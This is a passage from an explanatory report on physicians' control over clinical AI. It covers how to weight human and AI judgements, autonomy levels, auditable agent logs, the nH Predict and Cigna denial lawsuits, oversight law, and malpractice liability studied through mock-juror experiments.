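A physician can see the AI's output from the start or form a judgement first. Seeing it early might draw attention to something the physician would have missed. It can also anchor the physician to the AI's answer, so that an opinion that feels independent is partly copied. In the formula, anchoring raises the correlation between the physician's errors and the AI's, which makes the physician's agreement weaker evidence that the AI is right.

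Physicians who judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation keep their opinion separate from the AI's, but they may then defend what they have already decided. In the 2023 sepsis study, the clinicians who ignored the AI had usually settled on a treatment from their first assessment. Several then criticised the AI's recommendation without reconsidering their own choice.

In two versions of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues made the AI's output available from the start of a reading. In the third, 35 radiologists read each case alone before reading it again with the AI. Neither arrangement showed a clear average gain from the AI. The researchers did not design the comparison to test reading order, and different radiologists took part in each version, so they could have missed a moderate effect of order. Still, judging first evidently isn't enough to make people combine their own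 reading well with the AI's.

If physicians record an estimate before they see the AI's, a hospital can compare both with what happened to the patients and work out σh, σa and the correlation between the errors. Without separate estimates, it cannot calculate how much weight to give its physicians' estimates. Software could then combine the two, and the physician would contribute an estimate instead of correcting the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people might respond strategically, for instance by reporting 95% when they believe 80% to pull the average towards their own view.

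Another arrangement uses the AI only as a safety net. Jia and colleagues describe a system in which radiologists read images without seeing the AI's predictions and get a warning only if they miss a lesion that the AI detected with high confidence. The radiologist can then recheck a specific place, which is easier than deciding how much to adjust a probability.

### What a physician owes a machine that disagrees

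Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly. Many think that people should become less confident when they learn that a peer disagrees, perhaps moving halfway to the peer's view. Others think that a person who has in fact reasoned well may remain just as confident. If an AI system were a physician's peer, the first view would match the formula, which gives equal weights to estimates with equal and independent errors.

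An AI system is rarely a peer in this sense. It may have been trained on far more X-rays than the physician has read, but have no information from examining the patient. A human colleague who disagrees can also explain why, and the physician may realise that the colleague has missed the broken hip or noticed a drug interaction. Physicians who treat the AI as a peer therefore give its output too much weight in some cases and too little in others.

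The physician's view can still deserve some weight when the AI is more accurate overall, as the weight of 0.2 in the first example shows. Deferring completely to the AI is the simplest policy when it is usually right, but it is justified only if physicians have no independent information to add, or add it so badly that they do more harm than good. Agarwal's findings on radiologists suggest that the second condition is common, at least for image reading.

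A third policy is to act on the diagnosis when the physician and AI agree and to ask a second physician when they don't. Suppose the first physician gives the right yes-or-no diagnosis in 80% of cases and the AI in 88%, with independent errors. They disagree in about 27% of cases, and the AI is right in 65% of those. Always deferring to the AI gives 88% accuracy. If a second physician settles the disagreements, and is also right 80% of the time with errors independent of both, accuracy rises to 92%.

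That advantage depends on the second physician being independent. Cases that confuse one physician tend to confuse another, and if the second is right in only 70% of the disputed cases, overall accuracy falls to 89%, hardly better than deferring to the AI. The policy also becomes worse than deferring once the AI is right more than about 94% of the time, because two physicians who agree with each other are then more likely to be wrong than the AI they disagree with. And the policy never catches mistakes that the first physician and the AI share, because the second physician is consulted only when they disagree.

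One clinician in the 2023 sepsis study said that if the AI disagreed about how much fluid to give, they would "walk into the room", raise the patient's legs and do an ultrasound. An examination like this can produce evidence that neither the physician nor the AI had, whereas a second opinion on the same record relies on much of the same evidence. Examination is not always possible, and some tests are risky or slow, but when a quick and safe one exists, the physician should do it before deciding whose judgement counts for more.

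### Whether the decision suits the patient

These experiments mostly score physicians on accuracy, or on agreement with the AI or with other physicians. Hardly any measure whether the final choice fits what the patient wants. The radiology experiment comes closest to showing why this matters. Agarwal and colleagues inferred from the radiologists' recommendations how bad each radiologist considered a false alarm compared with a missed abnormality. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad, which implies recommending follow-up whenever the probability of an abnormality is above one third.

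A radiologist with that threshold who raises their estimate from 30% to 36% after seeing the AI's output will recommend follow-up. If the specialists think the abnormality is present, the decision counts as correct in the experiment. But a frail patient who dreads further tests might want follow-up only above 50%, and the earlier estimate would have led to a better choice for her. Likewise, a study could find no improvement in accuracy even though decisions suit patients better.

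The physicians in the 2026 sepsis study disagreed about which outcome to predict. One favored mortality, since nothing else matters to a patient who dies. Another was more concerned with getting patients off vasopressors. No patient or relative was there to say what the patient would have cared about, and the records contained little information about this.

Researchers could test this with the same kind of experiment. They would give physicians cases in which patients state their priorities, make those priorities conflict with the system's built-in value weights in half the cases, and count how often the final treatment matched the patient's priorities. Physicians might be much better at weighing these priorities than they are at weighing probabilities. A patient's reasons for refusing another week in hospital are often missing from the record, so a physician who has heard them has information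 that the AI lacks.

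## How much control physicians have in practice

A physician who has heard why a patient dreads another week in hospital can use that knowledge only if the AI system and the hospital that runs it allow it. Requiring a physician to approve every recommendation, which is the usual assurance, gives physicians less control than it seems to, because they may be unable to see or change what produced the recommendation.

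In the earlier case, one system used a likelihood ratio of 4 and recommended treatment, while another used a ratio of 2 and did not. A physician who can only approve or reject the first system's advice sees just the recommendation to treat. One who can also see the ratio might notice that it comes from a study of much sicker patients, and one who can change it can enter 2, after which the system no longer recommends treatment. A physician who can't see or change the ratio may still reach the right decision, but has to redo the calculation mentally.

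*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, a June 2026 article, argues that rules should require more than a human in the loop. It calls for minimum conditions for "meaningful human control", which generally means oversight that can change what happens. How much a physician can change depends partly on how much the software does before anyone reviews its work.

### Five levels of autonomy

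Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint article in the Journal of Medical Internet Research.

| Level | What the AI system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Supplies information | A tool that summarises the research on a drug |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends an option, which the clinician then has to carry out | Watson for Oncology's colour-coded treatments |
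| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action and waits for a clinician to authorise it for that patient | A record system that fills in a set of orders for a physician to sign |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits without authorisation for each case | UpDoc, which adjusts insulin within limits that clinicians set |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts as it goes | An agent that would manage heart failure independently, as the US government has proposed |

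These examples are approximate, because Liu and Liu classify a task and action in a particular workflow, not a whole product. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes software that drafts replies to patients' messages and, in some configurations, sends them. The same software would be at A2 in a clinic where a nurse approves each reply and at A3 in one where nobody does.

Two boundaries on the scale matter most. One is between A1 and A2, where the software starts to prepare actions that are ready to carry out. Liu and Liu want a clinician to give explicit, informed authorisation for each patient before these actions are carried out. At A1, a physician has to write an order whether or not they agree with the advice. At A2, agreeing may take one click, while disagreeing still means writing a different order, so a tired physician has a reason to agree.

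At A3, the software starts to act without authorisation for the particular case. If the physician does nothing at A2, the patient gets no drug, but at A3 the patient gets whatever the system chose. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a nurse welcomed the idea of a system that coordinates the next steps automatically, but would still want to know what it had done. At A3, staff may learn this too late to prevent a mistake, although it can help them avoid repeating it.

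The scale describes who releases an action, which is a poor guide to who set the weights. Watson for Oncology only gave advice, but oncologists could not change its built-in preferences. UpDoc acts by itself, but a clinician chooses the target it works towards. A physician can therefore have more control over the weights at A3 than at A1.

Liu and Liu do not treat the higher levels as goals. They think A1 or A2 may remain appropriate for some tasks, and they want hospitals to reduce or suspend a system's authority when the conditions that justified it no longer hold. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes a tier of tasks that hospitals should never delegate. These include high-stakes judgments that are hard to verify, urgent, or potentially irreversible. But urgency also impairs physicians' judgment, so this rule protects patients only if physicians do better than the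 software under the same pressure.

### An agent that records its steps

Bao and colleagues built Decision2Care, an agent they compared with MIRA, to let physicians see what produced a recommendation. A language-model agent writes out its reasoning, but that explanation may omit the findings that led to its decision. Decision2Care's model answers fixed questions with probabilities instead of writing text, and a separate program, the controller, uses fixed rules to turn those probabilities into actions.

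The agent uses two kinds of question. In the first, the model gives a probability to each option in a list, such as possible diagnoses or next steps, and the controller picks the most probable. In the second, the model estimates the probability that a statement is true, such as that a certain blood test should be ordered now, and the controller orders the test if the probability is at least 0.5. The agent answers an average of 233 questions per patient and logs each one with the information available at the time, the probabilities and the rule applied.

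The agent diagnosed 86.5% of the 546 emergency admissions correctly, taking a median of 2.2 seconds. It was about as accurate as the weakest of the three language models that Bao and colleagues tried in MIRA, and significantly less accurate than the other two. A hospital might accept the lower accuracy to get decisions it can check.

One patient had abdominal pain soon after gallbladder surgery. From the history alone, the agent assigned a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, even though it had been removed, and 0.05 to a clot in the lung, the correct diagnosis. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal CT scan and to 0.96 after a chest CT. A physician reading the log can see both the initial error and the scan that corrected it.

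Because the agent is so fast, researchers can also remove a finding and repeat the diagnosis.

| Evidence removed | Patients who had it | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | 24.4 points |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | 16.4 points |
| Lipase and amylase | 152 | 9.9 points |
| Lipase and amylase, in pancreatitis only | 37 | 54.1 points |

Lipase and amylase are enzymes that rise in the blood when the pancreas is inflamed, so the agent was relying on the right evidence. The fall of 54.1 points means it lost 20 of the 37 diagnoses. Removing routine blood tests, the physical examination or vital signs changed accuracy by no more than 1.3 points. The agent may still have given weight to those findings, because other evidence can support the same diagnosis. If a CT report already describes an inflamed appendix, the agent will still make the diagnosis without an examination that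 pointed the same way.

The same method helped explain the agent's worst mistakes, the four of 546 cases in which it was confident but wrong. Bao and colleagues traced each error to a single imaging report. When they removed that report, the agent got three of the four cases right. The fourth patient had pancreatitis, but an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the agent adopted that diagnosis. It had never ordered pancreatic enzyme tests. When the researchers added the patient's lipase result, the agent's diagnosis was still wrong, though its confidence fell to 0.62.

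### What the log leaves fixed

A reviewer can inspect the rule that orders a test at a probability of 0.5, but the designers chose that cut-off. By the logic of treatment thresholds, 0.5 is right if ordering a needless test is as bad as failing to order a useful one. That seems wrong for lipase, since the test needs only a blood sample and missing pancreatitis can be dangerous. If the agent gave the lipase test a probability of 0.4, a physician reading the log would see that it narrowly missed the cut-off and could order it. But the agent still wouldn't order the test for the next patient with a 0.4 unless someone changed the rule.

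The agent also uses 0.5 to decide whether to warn about an allergy. In one patient with appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, the check correctly rejected two related drugs and then accepted a third combination. But if the agent's scores were accurate probabilities, a drug with a 40% chance of causing an allergic reaction would pass without a warning. Few physicians would accept a risk that high when another antibiotic was available. Bao and colleagues tested whether the agent's confidence in its diagnoses separates right answers from wrong ones. They say that a hospital would still need to check whether a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% probability.

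A physician also has little control over how the agent weights evidence. The log shows that a chest CT moved the probability of a clot from 0.45 to 0.96, but not why the model gave the scan so much weight. The physician can reduce that weight to zero by removing the report, but can't tell the agent to count it half as much. A hospital could have more control, because the designers have published their code and it could use a different cut-off or replace the model. Hospitals should probably make most changes to general rules, since they can test them on past patients first. The exception is a cut-off that depends on what a patient wants, which a physician would need to adjust during the appointment.

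### Little time to review

Bao and colleagues also asked three intensive-care clinicians to predict which of 72 patients would die, and then to review the agent's predictions for the same patients. Each review took a median of 1.2 minutes. At that rate, a clinician would need an hour to review 50 predictions, which the agent produces in under two minutes. Review would probably take longer in practice, because these clinicians had just spent several minutes studying each case.

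The review also did not expose most of the errors. The researchers deliberately included many wrong predictions, and the agent was wrong about 90-day survival in 33 of the 72 cases. The clinicians rated its prediction as at least defensible in 182 of 216 reviews. Even if all 34 unfavourable ratings were for wrong predictions, the clinicians accepted a wrong prediction as defensible in at least 65 of 99 reviews. They were not necessarily careless, because a sensible estimate of survival can turn out to be wrong, and in 20 of the 33 cases at least two of the three clinicians had made the wrong prediction too. But the experiment suggests that physicians will miss many errors even with a good log and enough time, so a hospital should not rely on their approval to catch them.

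Jialin Liu, who co-wrote the five-level scale, warns that checking AI output can also divert physicians from their own reasoning. A hospital can reduce this burden by asking them to check only the doubtful cases. In one test, Decision2Care kept the 269 diagnoses in which it was most confident and sent the other 277 for review. Four of the diagnoses it kept were wrong, as were 67 of those it sent, so a clinician would find about one error in every four reviews, compared with one in eight if they reviewed everything. Bao and colleagues set the confidence cut-off so that Decision2Care would keep about half of the cases. A hospital that cared more about the four missed errors than about its clinicians' workload would set it higher.

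The selection is also less reliable when the evidence is misleading. When the researchers replaced each patient's decisive results with normal ones, the agent sensibly kept only 4.2% of its diagnoses, but about one in six of those was wrong.

### Mandatory use and targets

A hospital can require physicians to consult a system for every patient and still describe the final decision as theirs. Their control then depends largely on how hard it is to disagree with the system. If a physician must give a written reason for each override but not for each acceptance, accepting takes less time. The hospital could keep requiring reasons for overrides, which help it learn from exceptions, and also ask for them in a random sample of acceptances. Legal worries may also lead physicians to accept the system's recommendations, particularly where the hospital has ordered them to use it.

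Targets are a stronger pressure. An employer can discourage staff from departing from a prediction, without forbidding it, by measuring how closely they follow it. Suppose a program predicts that each of a care coordinator's 50 patients will need 20 days in a nursing facility, 1,000 days in all, and the coordinator must keep the total within 1% of that. The coordinator then has 10 extra days for all 50 patients, and a single patient who needs two more weeks would exceed that margin. If the target applied to each patient separately, the margin would be about five hours. The coordinator could still override any prediction, but going over the margin would mean shortening another patient's stay or missing the target.

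### The nH Predict lawsuit

This example resembles what critics say happened at UnitedHealth, the largest case so far about AI and control over care. The dispute is about insurance coverage, so the patients' physicians never had to approve the program's output. They could recommend more care, but a patient whose insurer stops paying may have to leave or pay for the care themselves.

The program, nH Predict, comes from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family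 paid for nearly a year more, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care that its policies covered, knowing that about 90% of these denials were reversed on appeal and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The widely quoted "90% error rate" also comes from the lawsuit. It is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, not the error rate for all denials. If 0.2% of patients appeal, 10,000 denials lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 succeed at a 90% reversal rate. The reversal rate doesn't measure how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest may well be lower, though still high enough to harm many people.

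HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that federal investigators found that 97% of appealed denials processed by naviHealth were reversed. The rate for all the denied nursing-facility stays they examined was about 95%, so naviHealth's figure is weak evidence that the program in particular was at fault.

According to the newsletter, naviHealth's internal documents show that the company aimed in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected, and staff who missed that target risked discipline. If this is accurate, staff had very little freedom in practice to depart from the prediction. No court has yet ruled on whether the account is accurate.

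The courts have ruled more narrowly. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrode them, but allowed claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth's coverage documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The case therefore depends on who made the decisions, and the plaintiffs do not have to show that the program's predictions were inaccurate.

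The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, what the company's internal AI Review Board concluded about it, and how much money the company expected to save. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about this care, which should help show whether the company enforced the 1% target.

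However, UnitedHealth does not have to disclose nH Predict's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, because the court did not consider them relevant to a breach of contract. The plaintiffs may therefore learn whether staff were free to disagree with the program without learning how it weighed the evidence about Gene Lokken.

The order also cites an October 2024 US Senate staff report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The court used the Senate investigators' finding to judge which documents were relevant. The timing is suspicious, but the company could have changed other policies at the same time. The court ordered documents going back to 2017 partly so that the plaintiffs could compare the company's practices before and after 2019.

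UnitedHealth calls the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise", and the court left that question for later. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies any liability. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. On 1 September, according to the District Court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the later stages, so the class certification and trial dates may have changed.

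Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar class action. A complaint against Cigna alleges that its PxDx system let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second. If that is true, a physician approved every denial but could not have reviewed any of them. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reported that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked a California federal court to approve a class of 3 million members.

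### What the law requires

US law gives developers a reason to show how their software reached a recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on it. The FDA applies this test in its guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

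The test covers whether a physician could review the basis for a recommendation. It doesn't require the developer to let the physician change anything, or the hospital to allow enough time for the review. A program could pass by listing its studies and inputs, even if a physician with 30 patients signs whatever it recommends. If a product fails, its developer can still seek to market it through the FDA's ordinary process for devices.

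Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to meaningful control. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and stay alert to automation bias. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Another article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital would have trouble arguing that it had provided the necessary support if the physician it assigned had no time for oversight.

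These duties will apply to many AI medical devices from 2 August 2028. They were due to apply to AI in regulated products from August 2027, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed this. Once they apply, being able to reject an output will not by itself protect a physician from an employer who counts rejections. Article 14 also does not require developers to let physicians adjust a weight and run the calculation again.

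In the United States, physicians' organisations are still asking for such protections. An AMA resolution of November 2026 calls for laws to protect physicians who decline an AI recommendation. In June, its delegates had told it to press for laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous AI. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that these tools would have to work within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician. That wording could allow a system like UpDoc, if a physician prescribes it and sets its limits, but probably not one that a patient uses without a physician.

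### The AMA's standards for evidence and authority

The evidence attribution standards that the American Medical Association called for in June would help with the first part of control, knowing what a recommendation is based on. Depending on the tool, physicians might see the sources it used and a quality grade for each, which would let them notice when a recommendation depends on one weak trial. But a list of sources doesn't show how much each one influenced the answer, and a tool might cite a study that had no effect on it. Decision2Care's method of removing evidence and repeating the decision would be a useful check on such citations.

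The AMA makes more specific demands of insurers. It wants them to give the physician and the patient the clinical logic, sources and version history of any AI tool behind a denial, and to have the tool audited at least once a year and after any significant change. It also opposes using AI in place of a physician's review of coverage. The demand for disclosure is sound, even though physicians have an interest in making denials harder. Patients would also benefit if hospitals had to disclose the version history of their own tools.

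The AMA's non-binding framework of 13 October deals with how much an AI agent may do. Kallur summarises its four topics for health care providers to consider: the agent's function, the evidence and risks, the agent's authority and the oversight it needs, and who is accountable. Under the framework, providers should review the second and third topics regularly, because an agent's authority is supposed to depend on its performance.

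Decision2Care shows how demanding this principle could be. Of 148 patients with appendicitis, the agent was confident about 130 and diagnosed all of them correctly. Even with no errors in 130 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 2.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Before letting the agent work alone on such patients, a hospital that wanted to be equally sure of a rate below 0.1% would need about 3,000 consecutive cases without an error. Those cases would also have to include people whose pain turned out to be harmless, whom this benchmark left out. Success with appendicitis should not qualify the agent to diagnose pneumonia alone, since it diagnosed pneumonia correctly only 45.7% of the time.

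Under the framework, providers assessing accountability should consider how much authority and control each participant had, what they knew about the risks, and whether they could have prevented the harm. By that standard, a physician who signs an order with no realistic chance to review it should bear less responsibility than the hospital that set the pace of work.

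## Who is liable when the physician and the AI disagree

An injured patient has to sue a particular person or organisation and prove what that type of claim requires, so courts do not simply divide the blame according to how much control each party had. In a case about clinical AI, the patient will usually claim that somebody was negligent or that the software was a defective product.

### Negligence and product liability

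To win a negligence claim against a physician, a patient generally has to prove four things: the physician owed the patient a duty of care, the physician's conduct fell below the standard of care, this caused an injury, and the injury led to losses that money can compensate. A careless physician whose patient recovers unharmed therefore owes nothing. The standard of care is what the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances. It applies to conduct, so a physician who treats a patient sensibly is not negligent just because the patient dies.

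A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of physicians it employs, and it can be negligent itself, for instance by installing software it never tested. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) cites an outside evaluation in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, missed 67% of patients with sepsis. The FDA had not cleared the model, so checking it was up to the hospitals. If a physician was reassured by the absence of a warning, the patient might have a better claim against the hospital than against the physician.

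In the United States, a patient can bring a product liability claim on the grounds that a product was badly made, badly designed or sold without adequate warnings. In principle the patient does not have to prove that the maker was careless, but in design cases many courts ask whether a reasonable and safer design was available, which is nearly the same question. These claims are harder to make about software, because courts have often treated it as a service rather than a product. Makers of drugs and devices also generally have to warn only the physician, whom lawyers call a "learned intermediary". If the maker warns in the instructions that a program performs poorly in children and a physician uses it on a child anyway, the maker has a good defence.

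A patient misdiagnosed by an AI would have to show a defect in its design or warnings, because a wrong answer does not prove one. The agent MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of its test cases correctly, so it was wrong about 12 patients in every 100 while working as its designers intended.

### Following and overriding

The physician can follow or reject the AI's advice, and the advice can turn out to be right or wrong.

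| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The physician follows it** | The patient benefits and has no reason to sue | The patient may claim that the physician should have noticed the mistake, or that the software was defective |
| **The physician rejects it** | The patient may claim that the physician ignored a correct warning, but has no defective product to complain about | The patient benefits and has no reason to sue |

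A physician can therefore be sued either for following the AI or for overriding it. By the time of the lawsuit, everyone knows whether the advice was right, but the physician had to decide without knowing. In the earlier example, the AI was right in 65% of its disagreements with the physician. Always deferring to the AI is better than never deferring, but following it in 100 disagreements would still leave 35 patients who might sue.

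Courts should judge a physician's decision by whether it was reasonable when the physician made it. A physician who rejected a drug because of a past bad reaction that was missing from the patient's record has a good defence, particularly if the physician wrote the reason down. Citing only a feeling is a much weaker defence.

Liability also depends on what other physicians would have done. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes a JAMA article in which the law professor Nicholson Price and colleagues advised physicians to learn when to apply an algorithm and how much to trust it. Price and colleagues also argued that the law protects physicians who follow usual care, even when unusual advice would have been better. For example, if an AI system recommends twice the usual dose of a cancer drug and the physician gives it, the physician has departed from usual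 care because of a program's recommendation and may have to defend that choice if the patient is harmed. If the physician gives the usual dose and the cancer spreads, a lawsuit is difficult to win because most competent physicians would have done the same. Physicians therefore have a legal reason to follow AI mainly when it recommends what they already planned to do, which is when it helps least.

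Following usual care may not always protect physicians from liability. In 1974 the Washington Supreme Court held two ophthalmologists liable for failing to give a young woman a glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. The court reasoned that the test was inexpensive and harmless and that the disease could blind her. Few courts have followed that decision, but a patient could make the same argument against a radiologist who declined to run an inexpensive AI check on a scan.

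### Two experiments with mock jurors

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues have tested how the AI's output affects people's judgment of a radiologist. NEJM AI published their first experiment on 22 May 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* 2 Minute Medicine reports that the 1,334 participants were US adults aged 18 to 89. They read about lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage, or a lung cancer, which killed the patient. The researchers varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes.

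*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged an abnormality the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the lung-cancer case. Participants sided with the patient less often when the AI had missed the abnormality too. The AI's effect is the difference between these groups, since many people would sympathise with a brain-damaged patient whatever the software had found. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

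Telling participants about the AI's mistakes reduced the share who ruled against the radiologist. The figures they saw included the false discovery rate, which is the share of the AI's alarms that are false. This rate can be high even for good software. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI detects 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 98% of the other scans. It will raise 18 true alarms and about 20 false ones, so more than half of its alarms are false. A juror who hears only that the AI flagged the bleed may assume the radiologist ignored a near-certain warning.

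An average error rate can also mislead jurors in the radiologist's favour. An alarm from this AI has a likelihood ratio of 45 (0.90 divided by 0.02), which raises a 2% chance of a bleed to about 48%. For a patient whose symptoms already made a bleed 10% likely, the same alarm raises the probability to about 83%, and dismissing it would be much harder to justify. Lawyers should therefore give jurors the error rate for patients like the one who was injured, if anyone has measured it.

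The second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied how the radiologist used the AI. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient. Penn State says the researchers reused a case from their earlier work. In one version, the radiologist read the brain scan once, with the AI's output. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with it. In both versions, the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI found.

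About 75% of participants thought a radiologist who read the scan once had breached the duty of care, compared with 53% for a radiologist who read it twice. If the two groups were of equal size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants may have taken the second reading as a sign of diligence, though they could as easily have been harsher on someone who looked twice and still missed the bleed.

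A hospital might adopt double reading for legal protection, but that is not evidence that patients benefit. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists who read each case alone before reading it with the AI did not clearly improve. Double reading also takes time that, as Bettelheim notes, radiologists may not have.

### What mock jurors cannot show

Participants in these experiments read a short description and gave an opinion, whereas jurors in a real trial hear expert witnesses and cross-examination, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other. An expert for the defence could explain why a careful radiologist might have dismissed the alarm, and a judge might not let the jury hear about the AI's output. AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, lists the second study's inability to predict real-world outcomes as one of its limitations.

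Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, because the patient drops the claim, a judge dismisses it or the parties settle. Physicians win most of the cases that go to a verdict. A result of 72.9% against the radiologist is therefore a poor forecast of how often radiologists will lose. The differences between groups are more informative, and they could matter even in cases that settle, because lawyers consider what a jury might do when they negotiate.

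The experiments also cover only half of the harmful outcomes, because the radiologist always overlooked an abnormality that was there. In none of the cases did a radiologist act on a false alarm and put a patient through needless brain surgery, or doubt an AI system that had missed the disease but trust it anyway. According to AJMC, it is also unknown whether reading a scan twice would protect a radiologist when the AI fails to detect the abnormality.

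### How the fear of a lawsuit changes the decision

Bernstein worries that radiologists will practise defensive medicine, which means ordering scans and examinations to avoid being sued when the patient doesn't need them. The threshold formula shows how this could happen. The median radiologist in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment treated a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold for follow-up at one third. Suppose that an AI alarm makes a miss seem four times as bad, because the alarm would be evidence in a lawsuit. The threshold falls to

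1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

A patient with a 25% chance of disease now gets a follow-up scan that the same radiologist would not have recommended on medical grounds. The alarm affects the decision both as evidence, which may change the estimated probability of disease, and as a legal threat, which can lead the radiologist to recommend a scan even if that probability stays the same.

The threat of a lawsuit affects how physicians weigh the risk of missing an abnormality against the harm of unnecessary tests, in a way that neither they nor their patients chose. After the AI raises an alarm, a frail patient who dreads further tests may get too many. But if jurors are more forgiving when the AI has missed the abnormality too, a radiologist with a faint suspicion about a scan that the AI has cleared has less legal reason to pursue it. A patient who would want every suspicion checked may then get too few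 tests.

### The Alabama heart-screening case

Few courts have ruled on disputes like these. The Alabama Supreme Court came close in May 2023 in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.* (available on Justia). The software in that case applied fixed rules and was much simpler than current AI.

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, went for heart tests at Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and the family wanted to know who had inherited it. The clinic licensed a screening programme of up to 31 tests from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff carried out the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into the company's software. The software labelled each result normal or abnormal, and no doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic.

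The report labelled the ultrasound of Sampson's left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that he did not believe HeartWise had received the images, and that nobody had interpreted them while Sampson was alive. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him, in effect, that he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died 17 days later from an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

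Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives an incomplete account of the case, reporting that the developer escaped liability because its licence left the final medical decisions to doctors.

The licence mattered because it gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and the court concluded that the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing disease and referring patients to specialists. But the court also found that HeartWise was responsible for entering the measurements correctly and having accurate rules in its software. Alicia Sampson neither alleged nor had evidence that the company failed at either task. Her complaint did not allege a bad design, and neither of her experts testified to one. Her cardiology expert explicitly declined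 to criticise HeartWise and blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a programme built for people in their fifties.

The court revived the claim that HeartWise's advertising was fraudulent, because a jury could reasonably find that the company's website had helped persuade Sampson to take the tests. One justice disagreed, noting that Sampson had written on his intake form that he heard about the clinic from his sister. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors, but on the procedural ground that they had never asked the trial judge to dismiss those claims. The decision therefore did not settle whether the doctors were negligent.

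### Whether the physician absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human. Other writers have warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink", meaning that they would bear legal responsibility for the AI's mistakes.

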